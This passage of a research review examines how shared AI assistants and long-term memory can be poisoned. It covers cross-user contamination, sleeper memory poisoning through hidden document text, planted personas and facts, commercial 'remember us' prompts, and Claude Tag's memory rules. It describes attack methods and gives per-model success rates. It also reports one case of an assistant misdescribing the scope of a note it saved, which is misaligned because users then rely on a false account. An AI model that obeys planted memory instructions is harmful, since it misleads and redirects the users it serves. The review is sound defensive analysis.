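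A score of zero overstates how well the defence works, because the attacker in these tests wasn't working on anyone else's task. Correct sorting therefore kept the attacker's messages out of every other user's session. The researchers acknowledge that the defence does nothing against an attacker inside the group. They also warn that one person could open several accounts to get into several groups, and they leave attacks aimed at a particular group to future work.

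In the office example, a good sorting model would put the employee and the colleague in the same group, because both wrote about the same client. Clustering would mainly protect people in other departments who used the same assistant.

Keeping each person's history separate is a stricter measure. *AFA* (2026) tested it in conversations where several people took turns with GPT-4o. In this paper, a persona is a profile of the user, including details such as their interests, not a character the assistant plays. When everyone shared one history, the assistant's replies leaned slightly towards the wrong person's profile, with an average score of −0.025. When each user had a separate history and a stored profile, the average was +0.018 or +0.020, depending on whether the profile changed over time. It is unclear how much of this difference came from separating the histories, because the shared-history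 version had no stored profiles.

Hu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which employees share lessons about how to do a task, but the software looks up preferences only for the current user. The model can't request anyone else's, so it doesn't have to identify whose preference is whose. In their test of whether a model follows a user's coding rules, scores fell when the software also retrieved other people's preferences, from 69.3 to 67.4 out of 100 for Qwen 3.6 and from 57.6 to 50.1 for Google's Gemma 4.

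Part of that loss may have occurred simply because the model lacked some rules it needed, since the version with other people's preferences reserved only seven of its ten places for the current user. When the researchers removed that reservation and ranked all preferences by how well they matched the request, on average fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user.

### Contamination without an attacker

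Real colleagues seldom pose as someone with special authority, so it is useful to know what happens when nobody is attacking the assistant. Yang and colleagues, who ran the "last year" experiment with the hospital database, used MURMUR's Slack setting for part of their study. When the assistant wrongly applies one user's instruction to another user without any attack, they call it unintentional cross-user contamination, which they divide into three types.

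Semantic contamination changes what the assistant takes a word or name to mean. In one Slack test, a user and the assistant agreed that the "general" channel was only for official announcements. A later user asked the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was "general", but the assistant posted it in "random", where only half as many people could see it.

With transformation contamination, the assistant processes or presents results in a way that someone else wanted. One user asked for an action item at the end of every summary, and the assistant added one to another person's summary too. Procedural contamination affects the method the assistant uses. One user approved of leaving out messages with links when counting activity, since such messages are usually automated. The assistant then left them out when someone else asked for a ranking by total number of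 messages, which made the ranking wrong.

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions and matched each with up to three later tasks that GPT-4o could do correctly without them. They ran every pair three times. They also tested write-time sanitisation, in which a language model rewrites each exchange before the assistant stores it, keeping the facts and the task but removing personal preferences and local rules. If the model can't separate the two, it stores nothing.

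The table shows how often the earlier conversation changed the result of the later task, before and after cleaning. MIMIC-III and eICU are the two hospital databases.

| Type of contamination | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| Overall | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

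The Slack figure for each type comes from three conventions and at most 27 runs, so the differences between types are rough estimates. The overall drop from 57% to 6%, however, is too large to be due to chance.

Cleaning works well in Slack because the shared state there is conversation. Once the sanitiser has removed the sentence about the "general" channel, the assistant has no other instruction to avoid that channel. The hospital agent also stores the program it writes to answer each question and uses it as an example for similar questions. The sanitiser could delete a user's request to round the costs, but the stored program still rounded them, and the agent copied it.

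How much this matters depends on how closely the agent follows the old program. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the questions require combining at least three. Writing a new program for such a question is hard, so the agent copied the old one more often. This probably explains why cleaning almost eliminated transformation contamination in eICU but left it at 47% in MIMIC-III.

Procedural contamination was the hardest to remove from the databases. A rounding rule may be a single command that a better sanitiser could find and delete, but a method affects the whole program, including the order in which it combines tables and the intermediate results it calculates, so there may be no single line to delete. Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write a new program from a cleaned description of the task. They also suggest labelling stored material with the user and task it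 came from, although Hu and colleagues' results show that a model may ignore such labels.

Many of these errors would be hard to notice. In eICU without cleaning, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and only 2% produced no answer. In MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, because the altered program was more likely to break. An employee will at least try again after an error message, but may put a plausible wrong number in a report.

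MURMUR's template left open whether an instruction needs false authority to cross between users. The Slack results show that it doesn't, at least with GPT-4o and when the instruction is harmless. Nobody in Yang and colleagues' conversations claimed special authority, but the assistant still applied one person's wishes to another in more than half of the runs.

A persona planted in a channel is conversational text, so write-time sanitisation might remove it as easily as it removed the rule about "general". However, Yang and colleagues tested sanitisation only on honest conventions, and someone could try to preserve an instruction by disguising it as a fact about the project. Sanitisation could also remove rules that a team wants to share, such as a department's agreement that "last year" means the financial year.

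### What newer models do

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all four models in the MURMUR tests with stronger ones. The later studies don't repeat its attack on newer models, but some test related abilities.

The most encouraging result comes from *WeClawArena* (2026), which tests networks of agents that work for different people. Two language models judged whether each attack succeeded. In the security tests, 42% or 50% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded, depending on the judge. One judge found that none of the 105 attacks on the newer Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, and the other found that two did. Other developers' models did much worse than Opus 4.7, with attack success rates of 43% to 48% for Kimi K2.5 and 56% to 60% for DeepSeek V3.2.

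More capable models therefore aren't necessarily more vulnerable, though MURMUR's figures might suggest they are. But a network of separate agents differs from one assistant with a common transcript, because an agent in a network can treat a message from someone else's agent with suspicion, whereas a shared assistant is supposed to take instructions from everyone in the channel. Even Opus 4.7 fell for 9% to 14% of the attacks that *WeClawArena* classes as governance.

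*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tests a setting closer to that of the shared assistant. In one test, a model receives requests from several people, along with each person's level of authority, and must choose which to follow. For example, a chief executive might want to halt a project that an engineer wants to continue. The score, $F_1$, falls when the model accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 96.9 out of 100. GPT-5.4, also a 2026 model, scored only 74.4.

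The best scores suggest that a strong model can tell people apart by just a name in the text if it also knows who outranks whom. This makes the cause Patlan and colleagues propose look less like a fixed limit of language models. But the test was easier than a real channel, because all the requests arrived together and the model had been asked to sort them. In the office example, the instruction is a week old, and the colleague hasn't said anything that conflicts with it. With two employees of the same rank, the model would also have no hierarchy to go by.

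Models carried out the right requests less often when people disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 94.2% of cases when the requests were compatible and in 86.8% when they conflicted. The drop was smaller for GLM-5.3, an open model, from 94.2% to 91.2%.

Privacy tests also show that results from one-to-one chats don't carry over to groups. *MuPPET* (2026) gives an assistant background knowledge about a user and places it in a group conversation, where everyone can read its replies. The models revealed substantially more private information in the group than in one-to-one tests. An assistant that passes a company's safety checks in a private chat could behave worse in a channel, although this study measured leaks, not jailbreaks.

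A model can also become less guarded as a conversation continues. In another test in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, the assistant had to protect confidential information such as salaries while some users tried to get it by role-playing or falsely claiming permission. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, and a busy project channel can run to hundreds of exchanges. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall privacy score was 99.9, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who did have permission. A company that wants a useful assistant may not accept that much caution.

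## Instructions planted in long-term memory

MURMUR's planted messages worked because they stayed in a transcript that the model kept reading. Long-term memory can carry an instruction beyond a single transcript, because the software gives the instruction to the model again when someone opens a new chat.

### The memory cycle

Most memory systems follow the same steps. The assistant, or a separate program that monitors the conversation, picks out something that seems worth keeping and saves it as a short note, for example that the user likes brief summaries, in a file or database outside the conversation. When someone makes a new request, the software searches for relevant notes. Many systems do this by turning the request and every note into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then picking the notes whose lists are closest to the request's. The software then places those notes in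 the context window, where the model reads them together with the request.

*No Attacker Needed* uses write, read and answer functions to describe the same cycle for a team's agent. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes it for an assistant that remembers a single user. A context reset clears the conversation in which someone planted a note but leaves the note in long-term memory. The note can therefore lie dormant through any number of new conversations until a search retrieves it for a later request.

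The rewriting step can make a planted instruction look more trustworthy. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context window. The saved preference looks like a note about the user, with no sign that it came from a stranger.

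Similarity search can also supply the trigger. In the office example, a note about the client is close in meaning to questions about the client, so the search will tend to retrieve it for those questions and not for others. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT instead puts all of a user's saved memories in the context window, and the model has to pick out the relevant ones.

### Sleeper memory poisoning

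Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls a document, web page or shared file that the victim will ask an assistant about, and hides text in it to get the assistant to save a false note about the victim. The attacker can't read or edit the memory store and takes no part in later conversations.

The researchers tested 700 pairs of documents and false notes. Of these, 500 were meant to change what the assistant says, for example by recording that the user favours a certain brand. The other 200 were meant to change what an agent does, for example where it sends files. For the later stages, the researchers put 400 of the notes directly into memory and started new sessions, half of them on a related subject. This gave every model the same number of later tests, even if it had saved few notes itself.

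The first two columns of figures below show how often a model that manages its own memory saved the false note. The last two show how often it followed a note already in its context window, in sessions on a related subject.

| Model | Saved, notes about answers | Saved, notes about actions | Followed, notes about answers | Followed, notes about actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
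| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

A saved note must be retrieved before a model can follow it, and retrieval depended heavily on the session's subject. When a separate model chose which notes to retrieve, it picked the planted one in 90% to 98% of sessions related to the note's subject but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. Even with the note in context, models followed it in at most 17% of unrelated sessions. A planted note of this kind would mostly have no effect until someone raised its subject, so a person who tested the assistant on other topics would probably see nothing wrong.

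Multiplying the success rates of the three stages gives an estimate for the whole chain. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and notes about actions, 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 gives about 4%, close to the lowest rate that Pulipaka and colleagues measured for the whole chain (3.0%). The highest rate for notes about actions was 66.0%. For notes about answers, the chain succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related sessions.

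The wording of the attack may explain much of the difference between GPT-5.4's result here and its result in Xu and colleagues' tests, where it saved only three of 36 plants. When this study used a simpler attack from earlier work, GPT-5.4 saved just 3.0% of the notes about answers. The surrounding software also matters. GPT-5.5 saved fewer notes when the researchers presented its documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's products. A low rate in one test is therefore weak evidence that the same model will resist attacks in another product or from someone who tries harder.

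Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused outright to save suspicious notes more often than the other models did, and it still saved relatively few notes about actions when the researchers gave it the other products' set-ups. The researchers suspect this is due to its safety training. But once a note was in its context window, Claude followed it in 60% to 69% of related sessions, a rate similar to the other models'. A company that switched to Claude but kept a memory store that another model had filled would lose most of this protection, because the notes would already be there.

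In every case, a separate memory program saved fewer false notes than the models themselves did. For notes about answers, its rate ranged from 13.6% with Claude to 86.4% with DeepSeek.

Pulipaka and colleagues also took some attacks that had succeeded in the main tests and tried them by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because these attacks had already worked, the counts show that real products can save such notes but don't measure how often they would.

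### Keeping false notes out of memory

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save what a document asks it to save. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a plain instruction of this kind and an automatically refined version. They also tested marking, in which the software labels outside text as untrusted and adds a strict reminder, and marking combined with the plain instruction. The table shows how many notes about answers the models still saved.

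| Model | Plain instruction | Refined instruction | Marking | Plain instruction and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 0.0% | 69.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% | 0.4% | 78.8% | 68.2% |

The plain instruction stopped every attack on Gemini but hardly any on GPT-5.4. Marking worked well for GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek still saved more than three-quarters of the notes. The refined instruction looks best, with rates of 6.2% or less on every model, and the models still saved things when their users asked them to. However, it worked partly because the attacker didn't know about it. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, Kimi's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% and DeepSeek's from 0.4%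 to more than 20%, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero. Because the results vary so much between models, a company that changes its model would have to test its defences again.

Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations while it processes a document, gave more consistent results. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes on six models to tell poisoned documents from harmless ones. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random poisoned document higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best single-layer probes reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, and 125 training documents were enough for an AUROC above 0.95. The signal was clearest in the middle and later layers.

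A probe trained on one model was nearly useless on another, scoring 0.48 to 0.54. After the researchers rotated one model's activation space to line up with the other's, scores rose to between 0.74 and 0.85 for almost all pairs, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained on the target model itself. This suggests that different models process such attacks in partly similar ways.

Every vulnerable model paid more attention to the hidden text in successful attacks than in failed ones. But attention alone wasn't enough for an attack to succeed. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, paid noticeable attention to the hidden text and never saved the note.

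Probes need access to a model's activations, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. They also inspect the document that carries the attack, so they would have to run before the assistant saves anything. A saved note may look like any other preference, and these tests don't show that a probe could detect it. A company without access to activations could have another model scan each document first and remove suspicious passages. The best scanner, Google's Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 on locating the planted text.

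Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test remedies for a bad note that has already been stored, such as letting users review saved notes or recording where each note came from.

### Planted preferences, personas and facts

Whether planted content keeps working may depend on its type. Wang studied this using a broader concept, the Persistent Semantic Entity, which is hidden state that keeps influencing an agent after the step that created it. It has three parts, $(N, T, P)$. The binding $N$ connects a name to whatever the system runs or applies under that name. The trigger function $T$ determines which names an event activates, and $P$ describes how the effect spreads to other contexts.

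Suppose one agent registers a data-cleaning tool and sets it to that agent's preferred date format. A second agent later calls the tool by name, expecting a different format, and gets the wrong dates, but the log shows only a successful call.

Wang switched the three parts on and off in two small models. The planted content never appeared in the answers without a bound name. A bound name alone made it appear in 95% of trials on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 45% on Llama 3.1 8B, and adding the other two parts made little consistent difference. But the planted content entered through the name, so removing the name removed the attack, as Wang acknowledges. The experiment therefore can't show that names matter more than other ways of introducing the content.

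All 20 models in the main panel, which covered ten families, were susceptible, at rates from 20% for a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters to 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and a large Qwen model. Wang suspects that the smallest models failed to follow the planted instructions, which was also the likely reason for GPT-4.1-nano's low scores in MURMUR. Size alone doesn't explain the rates, since Kimi K2, the largest model at a trillion parameters, had a rate of 50%.

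Wang makes a stronger claim about persistence in the abstract on the conference's website, which counts nine families. According to that abstract, planted preferences, personas and instructions all persisted at 100% over ten turns, while models corrected false facts that conflicted with their knowledge. Wang withdraws part of this in the full paper. Besides the fading persona in Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports a longer test on three other models, with five trials of each kind. The table shows how many trials contained the planted content at the start and 20 turns later. The two Qwen models had identical results.

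| Planted content | Qwen2.5-coder 3B and 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Persona | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
| False fact | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Instruction | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |

Only preferences lasted on every model. Wang's explanation is that a model can check a false claim about the capital of France against what it learned in training, but has no such check for a preference for one programming language. That fits GPT-4o-mini but not the Qwen models, which came to accept the false facts. In three of the 12 combinations of model and content, the effect was absent at the start and present in every trial by turn 20, so a check immediately after planting would have missed it. Five trials can suggest a direction, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

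The personas in these tests were styles of speech, such as a pirate's, and Wang measured persistence across the turns of a single conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Personas?* that models keep to an assigned persona less as a dialogue goes on, especially when they also have a task to complete, and that their answers become more like those of a model with no persona.

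Memory could undo this fading, because the software can add the persona again at the start of every session. Where the software puts the text may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a February 2026 incident in which a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, stopped answering as Paul and began to refer to Paul as someone else. The conversation history still contained the persona, but when the agent resumed, the software no longer added it to the system prompt. Putting it back there made the agent answer as Paul again. With the persona in the system prompt throughout, none of 46 attempts reproduced the failure.

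Paul's persona was legitimate, and nobody had planted it. But the agent that Xu and colleagues tested places its memory file before the system prompt in every session. A persona planted in such a file would start anew each session, in a position where Fraile Navarro's results suggest it would persist. None of these studies tested a persona planted this way.

### How the design of the memory matters

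MemoryDojo, published in November 2026, compares five open-source memory systems under the same attack. An agent works through a series of ordinary office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, each in a separate session with a fresh context window. In the main test, Yang and colleagues add planted text to one tool result in the first session and do not intervene again. The benchmark has 155 such series, some 60 sessions long. The figures below come from tests of GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, on 93 series that each stayed within one kind of task.

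| Memory system | Planted text saved | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Series with at least one affected task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the systems saved some form of the planted text almost every time, but the effects differed widely. Graphiti stores whole episodes but returns short facts about how things are related when searched. In one banking run the researchers inspected, the store contained the exact planted text, but the search results left it out. An administrator searching such a store for a bad entry might also miss it.

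Letta's last two figures are close together, which suggests that a planted instruction there either failed or affected most of the tasks that followed. Letta keeps a core memory that the model receives in every session. In longer series of mixed tasks, the planted instruction's effect weakened over time in the other four systems but stayed at about 15% of tasks in Letta, even after more than 30 sessions.

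Summarising material before storing it has not reliably stopped planted triggers.

A stronger attack, tuned to each memory system, increased the share of affected tasks in all five. In Letta, the share rose from 15.3% to 46.3%. When memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, all five systems retrieved the planted text less often, and in Letta it no longer affected any task. With Memora, it affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but those were spread over 45.2% of the series. A busy team's memory may therefore give some protection on any one request, but many people could still get an occasional bad answer.

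The planted text also spread within the memory store. An agent that acts on a planted note may save a record of what it did, and that record also contains the instruction. In the main test, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved planted text got at least part of it from newer notes, depending on the system. Deleting the original note may therefore leave working copies behind.

### Attempts by real companies

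Businesses already try to plant memories in other people's assistants. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (February 2026), Microsoft named the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, a defence that treats only documents as untrusted might not catch it.

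Microsoft examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Anyone can get ready-made tools for adding such a button to a website.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many assistants saved the instruction or recommended a company because of it. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The evidence shows that ordinary companies have a motive and the means to plant memories, but not how often they succeed.

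Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. It also suggests that security teams search email and Teams messages for links that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember".

### One person's memory and a team's memory

Most of this evidence concerns memory that belongs to one person, so the victim is whoever opened the malicious document. If a team shares the memory, as in Claude Tag's channel memory, the employee in the office example can plant a note that the assistant retrieves for the colleague a week later. The employee can do this by asking the assistant to remember something, without needing a document with hidden text.

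Shen Dong and colleagues presented MINJA, an early attack on shared memory, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). The attacker is an ordinary user who has no direct access to the memory store and plants records by sending the agent queries. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that this takes several turns of interaction, while their own attack needs a single document. *No Attacker Needed* later used a hospital agent to show that honest users can also affect each other through shared memory.

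A poisoned file could affect several people even if each has a private memory store. If ten colleagues each ask their own assistant about the file, it could plant the same note in all ten stores. Pulipaka and colleagues include shared workspace files among the possible routes, but they tested one user at a time. People could check their own stores, where a false note about themselves would be fairly easy to recognise. Microsoft's advice to delete unfamiliar memories is much harder to follow in a team's store, because other people created most of the entries and a planted note about a client could pass for something agreed in a meeting.

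There is less evidence that a planted memory can make an assistant drop its refusals. The false notes in *Hidden in Memory* promoted products, smeared competitors, recorded political beliefs or personal details, or redirected an agent's actions, and no category involved answering forbidden questions. Microsoft's cases were all commercial. One of Wang's planted instructions told models to set aside safety guidelines on request, but the results for instructions are pooled, so they don't show how often a model gave a harmful answer. The closest evidence is still *Beyond Similarity*, where the same person planted the memory and made the harmful request.

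Models followed planted notes at high rates, but they would probably be less likely to follow notes that told them to stop refusing requests. Pulipaka and colleagues found that notes worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference or a work procedure, because the model could follow them and still appear to do what the user had asked. Unlike a note about a favourite brand, a note that tells the model to answer anything conflicts with its safety training, which still applies each time the model reads the note.

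## Two products compared: Claude Tag's channel memory and ChatGPT's group chats

How far a planted note can spread in a real product depends on rules that the developer sets and can change. Anthropic's Claude Tag keeps notes for a whole team and reads them in later conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT group chats let several people talk to the assistant together but save no memories from the conversation.

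### One assistant for a whole channel

Anthropic released Claude Tag in beta to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 June 2026, and it was still in beta in November. Anyone in a Slack channel can type @Claude to give it a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that works with everyone there, so one person can continue what another started. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, quotes Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, who called the company's earlier tools "single-player" and this one "multiplayer".

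An administrator decides which tools and code Claude can access in each channel. Everyone in a channel gets the same access because Claude uses its own accounts, not those of the person asking. Tenable, a security company that works with Anthropic, points out that an invitation to a channel gives the newcomer no new permissions of their own but does let them direct an agent that has some. In July, Claude could use people's own connected accounts only in direct messages. By October, Anthropic also let Claude use them in a channel for the owner's tasks, if the owner agreed.

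Each Slack thread has its own session, and sessions don't share state directly. By October there was also a session for messages outside any thread. Anthropic replaced that session after about an hour of inactivity or after about a day. But any session can read the channel's history and its saved notes. In the office example, the employee's message could reach the colleague through the thread they both use, the channel's history or the saved notes.

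The colleague may not be able to see everything Claude has read. If someone deletes a Slack reply that is already in the session, Claude isn't notified and the reply stays there. An employee could post an instruction and delete it, and Claude might still follow it in that thread. Anthropic advises people to retract something by posting a new reply.

### Where a saved convention goes

By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Tag had three kinds of notes. Channel notes cover one channel's conventions and decisions, and Claude reads them only there. Workspace notes cover the whole organisation's conventions. Claude can add to them from any public channel and reads them in every channel, including private ones. Claude also keeps separate notes on each one-to-one direct message conversation.

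The rules were looser in July. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, Claude Tag automatically shared memory from public channels with the whole workspace, so a decision recorded in a data engineering channel was available in an analytics channel. Anthropic's example of a saved instruction, that reports should go out as tables, would also have been available across the workspace if it had been saved in a public channel.

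| Where someone saves the convention | Where Claude could read it in July 2026 | Where Claude reads it in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel, for that channel | Every channel in the workspace | That channel |
| Public channel, for the whole workspace | Every channel in the workspace | Every channel in the workspace |
| Private channel | That channel | That channel |
| One-to-one direct message | Outside the channels' memory | That conversation |

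If an employee saves the convention in a public channel today, everyone who asks for a report there should get a table, including people who joined later. The analytics team should get its usual format unless Claude filed the convention as a workspace note. Claude files the notes, so who a note applies to can depend on how Claude interprets the request. In a private channel, the convention applies only to that channel's members, but they also get any conventions other people have put in the workspace notes. In a direct message, it applies only to the person who asked for it.

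Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that everything, including memories, would stay within the channels that administrators defined, and that a Claude set up for sales wouldn't pass memories to one set up for engineering. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that each private channel actually has its own identity, while all the public channels in a workspace share one. Under the July rules, the sales example was therefore true only if the sales channel was private.

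A later change weakens the separation between private channels and the rest of the workspace. In July, when a team made a private channel public, Claude stopped reading the notes it had saved there. By November, the notes stayed with the channel and Claude kept using them. Anthropic had promised that what Claude learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace, but a colleague who joins after the channel becomes public can now ask Claude what it remembers. A team would be wise to check the notes before making a channel public.

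### Who can change or delete a note

Anyone in a channel can ask Claude to list its notes for that channel and tell it to correct or forget one. This makes mistakes easy to fix, but it also lets a new member rewrite a convention the team has used for months. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag*, a guide from July, warns that anyone in the connected Slack workspace can call on Claude, even without a Claude account, unless the company restricts access. By default, then, people without accounts can change the notes too.

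An Owner, the most senior role in a company's Claude account, can also view, edit and delete the memory files. Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about the Admin role below it. In July, Admins could view the files but not change them, and the November page mentions only Owners. According to the help page *What is Claude Tag?*, Admins can do all three.

Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* explained in August that a deleted note disappears from the memory Claude reads, but earlier versions remain in storage. If someone deletes a Slack channel, its notes are deleted too, but any workspace notes Claude wrote from it remain. Claude can also read transcripts of a channel's past sessions when someone asks it to look back, so an instruction deleted from memory could come up again. In November, Anthropic still had no automatic time limit on how long it kept notes and transcripts.

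A channel member may be able to leave a standing instruction in Claude Tag's custom instructions as well as in its memory. Custom instructions go into the system prompt for a channel, a workspace or the whole organisation. Pluto Security found a setting that controls whether any member of a channel can edit that channel's instructions, and recommends restricting editing in sensitive channels.

### What Pluto Security's tests found

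Pluto Security tested Claude Tag in a live Slack workspace in July 2026. At the time, Claude Tag ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and the older memory rules applied. Pluto Security sells a security platform for workplaces that use AI, so it has a commercial interest in finding risks, though much of its report is favourable to Anthropic.

The testers had Claude save a harmless fact in one public channel. When a user who had never belonged to that channel asked about the fact in another public channel, Claude repeated it word for word and linked to the original message. Later, someone asked an open-ended question that didn't mention the fact, and Claude brought it up. It added that other people had recently asked about it, which revealed a little of what colleagues had been doing.

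Pluto Security attributes this to shared memory, and Anthropic's July documentation supports that reading. But Claude could also search public channels by keyword, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, and a search would explain the link to the original message just as well. The cause matters more under the November rules, which keep a channel note out of other channels but don't stop a search from finding the message that led to it.

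Claude's description of the note was also misleading. When it saved the fact, it told the user that the note would be available to future threads "in this channel", but the rules at the time made it available across the workspace. Someone who believed this might have saved things they wouldn't want the whole company to read.

Private channels kept information contained better. The same fact, saved in a private channel, did not come up in a public one. When the testers asked Claude from outside a private channel to summarise what people had said there, it told them nothing, even when the person asking was a member.

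The testers then tried prompt injection by putting orders in pasted support tickets, GitHub issues and project files. Claude refused to carry them out. In one test, a ticket contained an order to set up a daily routine, but the user asked only for a summary. Claude summarised the ticket, declined the order because it hadn't come from the user, and told the user to ask directly if they wanted a routine.

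Claude also refused when the testers had changed the channel's instructions to say that orders in tickets were approved in advance, though it still followed the harmless part of the changed instructions. For the office example, this suggests that a standing instruction from one member doesn't automatically make Claude do whatever later text tells it. Similarly, Claude followed a project file's rule for formatting a summary but ignored rules in such files that would have made it post messages elsewhere.

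These tests leave open the problem that the MURMUR experiments raised, where the order comes from a real user. Claude refused the hidden orders largely because nobody in the conversation had given them. When a channel member asked directly for a daily routine, one sentence was enough to create it, and nobody else had to approve it. The routine would keep running even if its creator left the company, unless someone also removed them from the channel. Anthropic encourages people to give Claude standing instructions in the same direct way, and tells them that such an instruction goes into the channel's memory and applies to everyone there.

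An employee who asked Claude to remember a new persona for a certain client would be using this ordinary feature. Claude might accept a change of tone but refuse a change in its rules of conduct. Pluto Security's tests don't show whether it would, because the company planted a fact rather than a persona. The company also doesn't give success rates, and it stresses that it didn't try every kind of attack and that a model's judgement can vary between attempts.

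The tests showed that a planted fact can last and spread. In its practical guide, Pluto Security goes somewhat further than this evidence and calls memory poisoning "viable", arguing that Claude would repeat a believable false claim about a company's operations to later users. But the planted fact was harmless, and Claude might check or question a false claim that contradicted something else in the channel.

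Since those tests, a saved note can now also influence whether Claude Tag joins a conversation without being mentioned. Until August, Claude Tag made that decision by judging each message separately. On 13 August, Anthropic announced in *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) that Claude now also considers the wider channel, its memory and its standing instructions. The colleague in the office example might therefore get a reply affected by a planted note without having asked Claude anything.

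### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI announced group chats on 13 November 2025 as a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. A week later, it began offering them worldwide on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. These plans are for individuals, but OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested that coworkers could use a group chat to draft an outline or research a topic.

OpenAI is now closing ChatGPT's group chats, and nobody has been able to start or join one since 9 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, existing groups in the UK are read-only, while groups elsewhere can still send messages for now. OpenAI says it is closing them to simplify ChatGPT and doesn't mention a safety problem, so we can infer little from the closure about whether the memory rules worked.

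At launch, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT would not use anyone's personal memory in a group chat or create new memories from the conversation. A false note in one member's private memory therefore shouldn't affect the group, and an instruction that someone gives in the group shouldn't carry over into another member's private chats.

Members share the conversation itself, with its files and images. Up to 20 people can join through a link, which anyone in the group can pass on. If someone turned an existing private chat into a group chat, ChatGPT copied the conversation into the new group. The copy would include any role-play instruction already in the conversation and any personal details that ChatGPT had drawn from the owner's memory in earlier replies, even though it could no longer consult that memory.

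A group chat can also have its own custom instructions, which OpenAI says can give ChatGPT a particular tone or personality. This ordinary feature can change ChatGPT's role for everyone in the chat, but it is not in itself a jailbreak.

If the employee in the office example posted the instruction about the client in a group chat, it could still affect the colleague a week later, because ChatGPT reads the conversation they share. But the colleague could scroll back through the chat, so they would have a better chance of finding the cause than a Claude Tag user whose assistant had picked up a note from another channel.

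As a safeguard, OpenAI also let one person's presence change the answers others received. If anyone under 18 used a group chat, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for the whole group. A workplace assistant could similarly limit its answers to what the least trusted person in the channel may see. Anthropic already lets administrators set up a channel's access this way.

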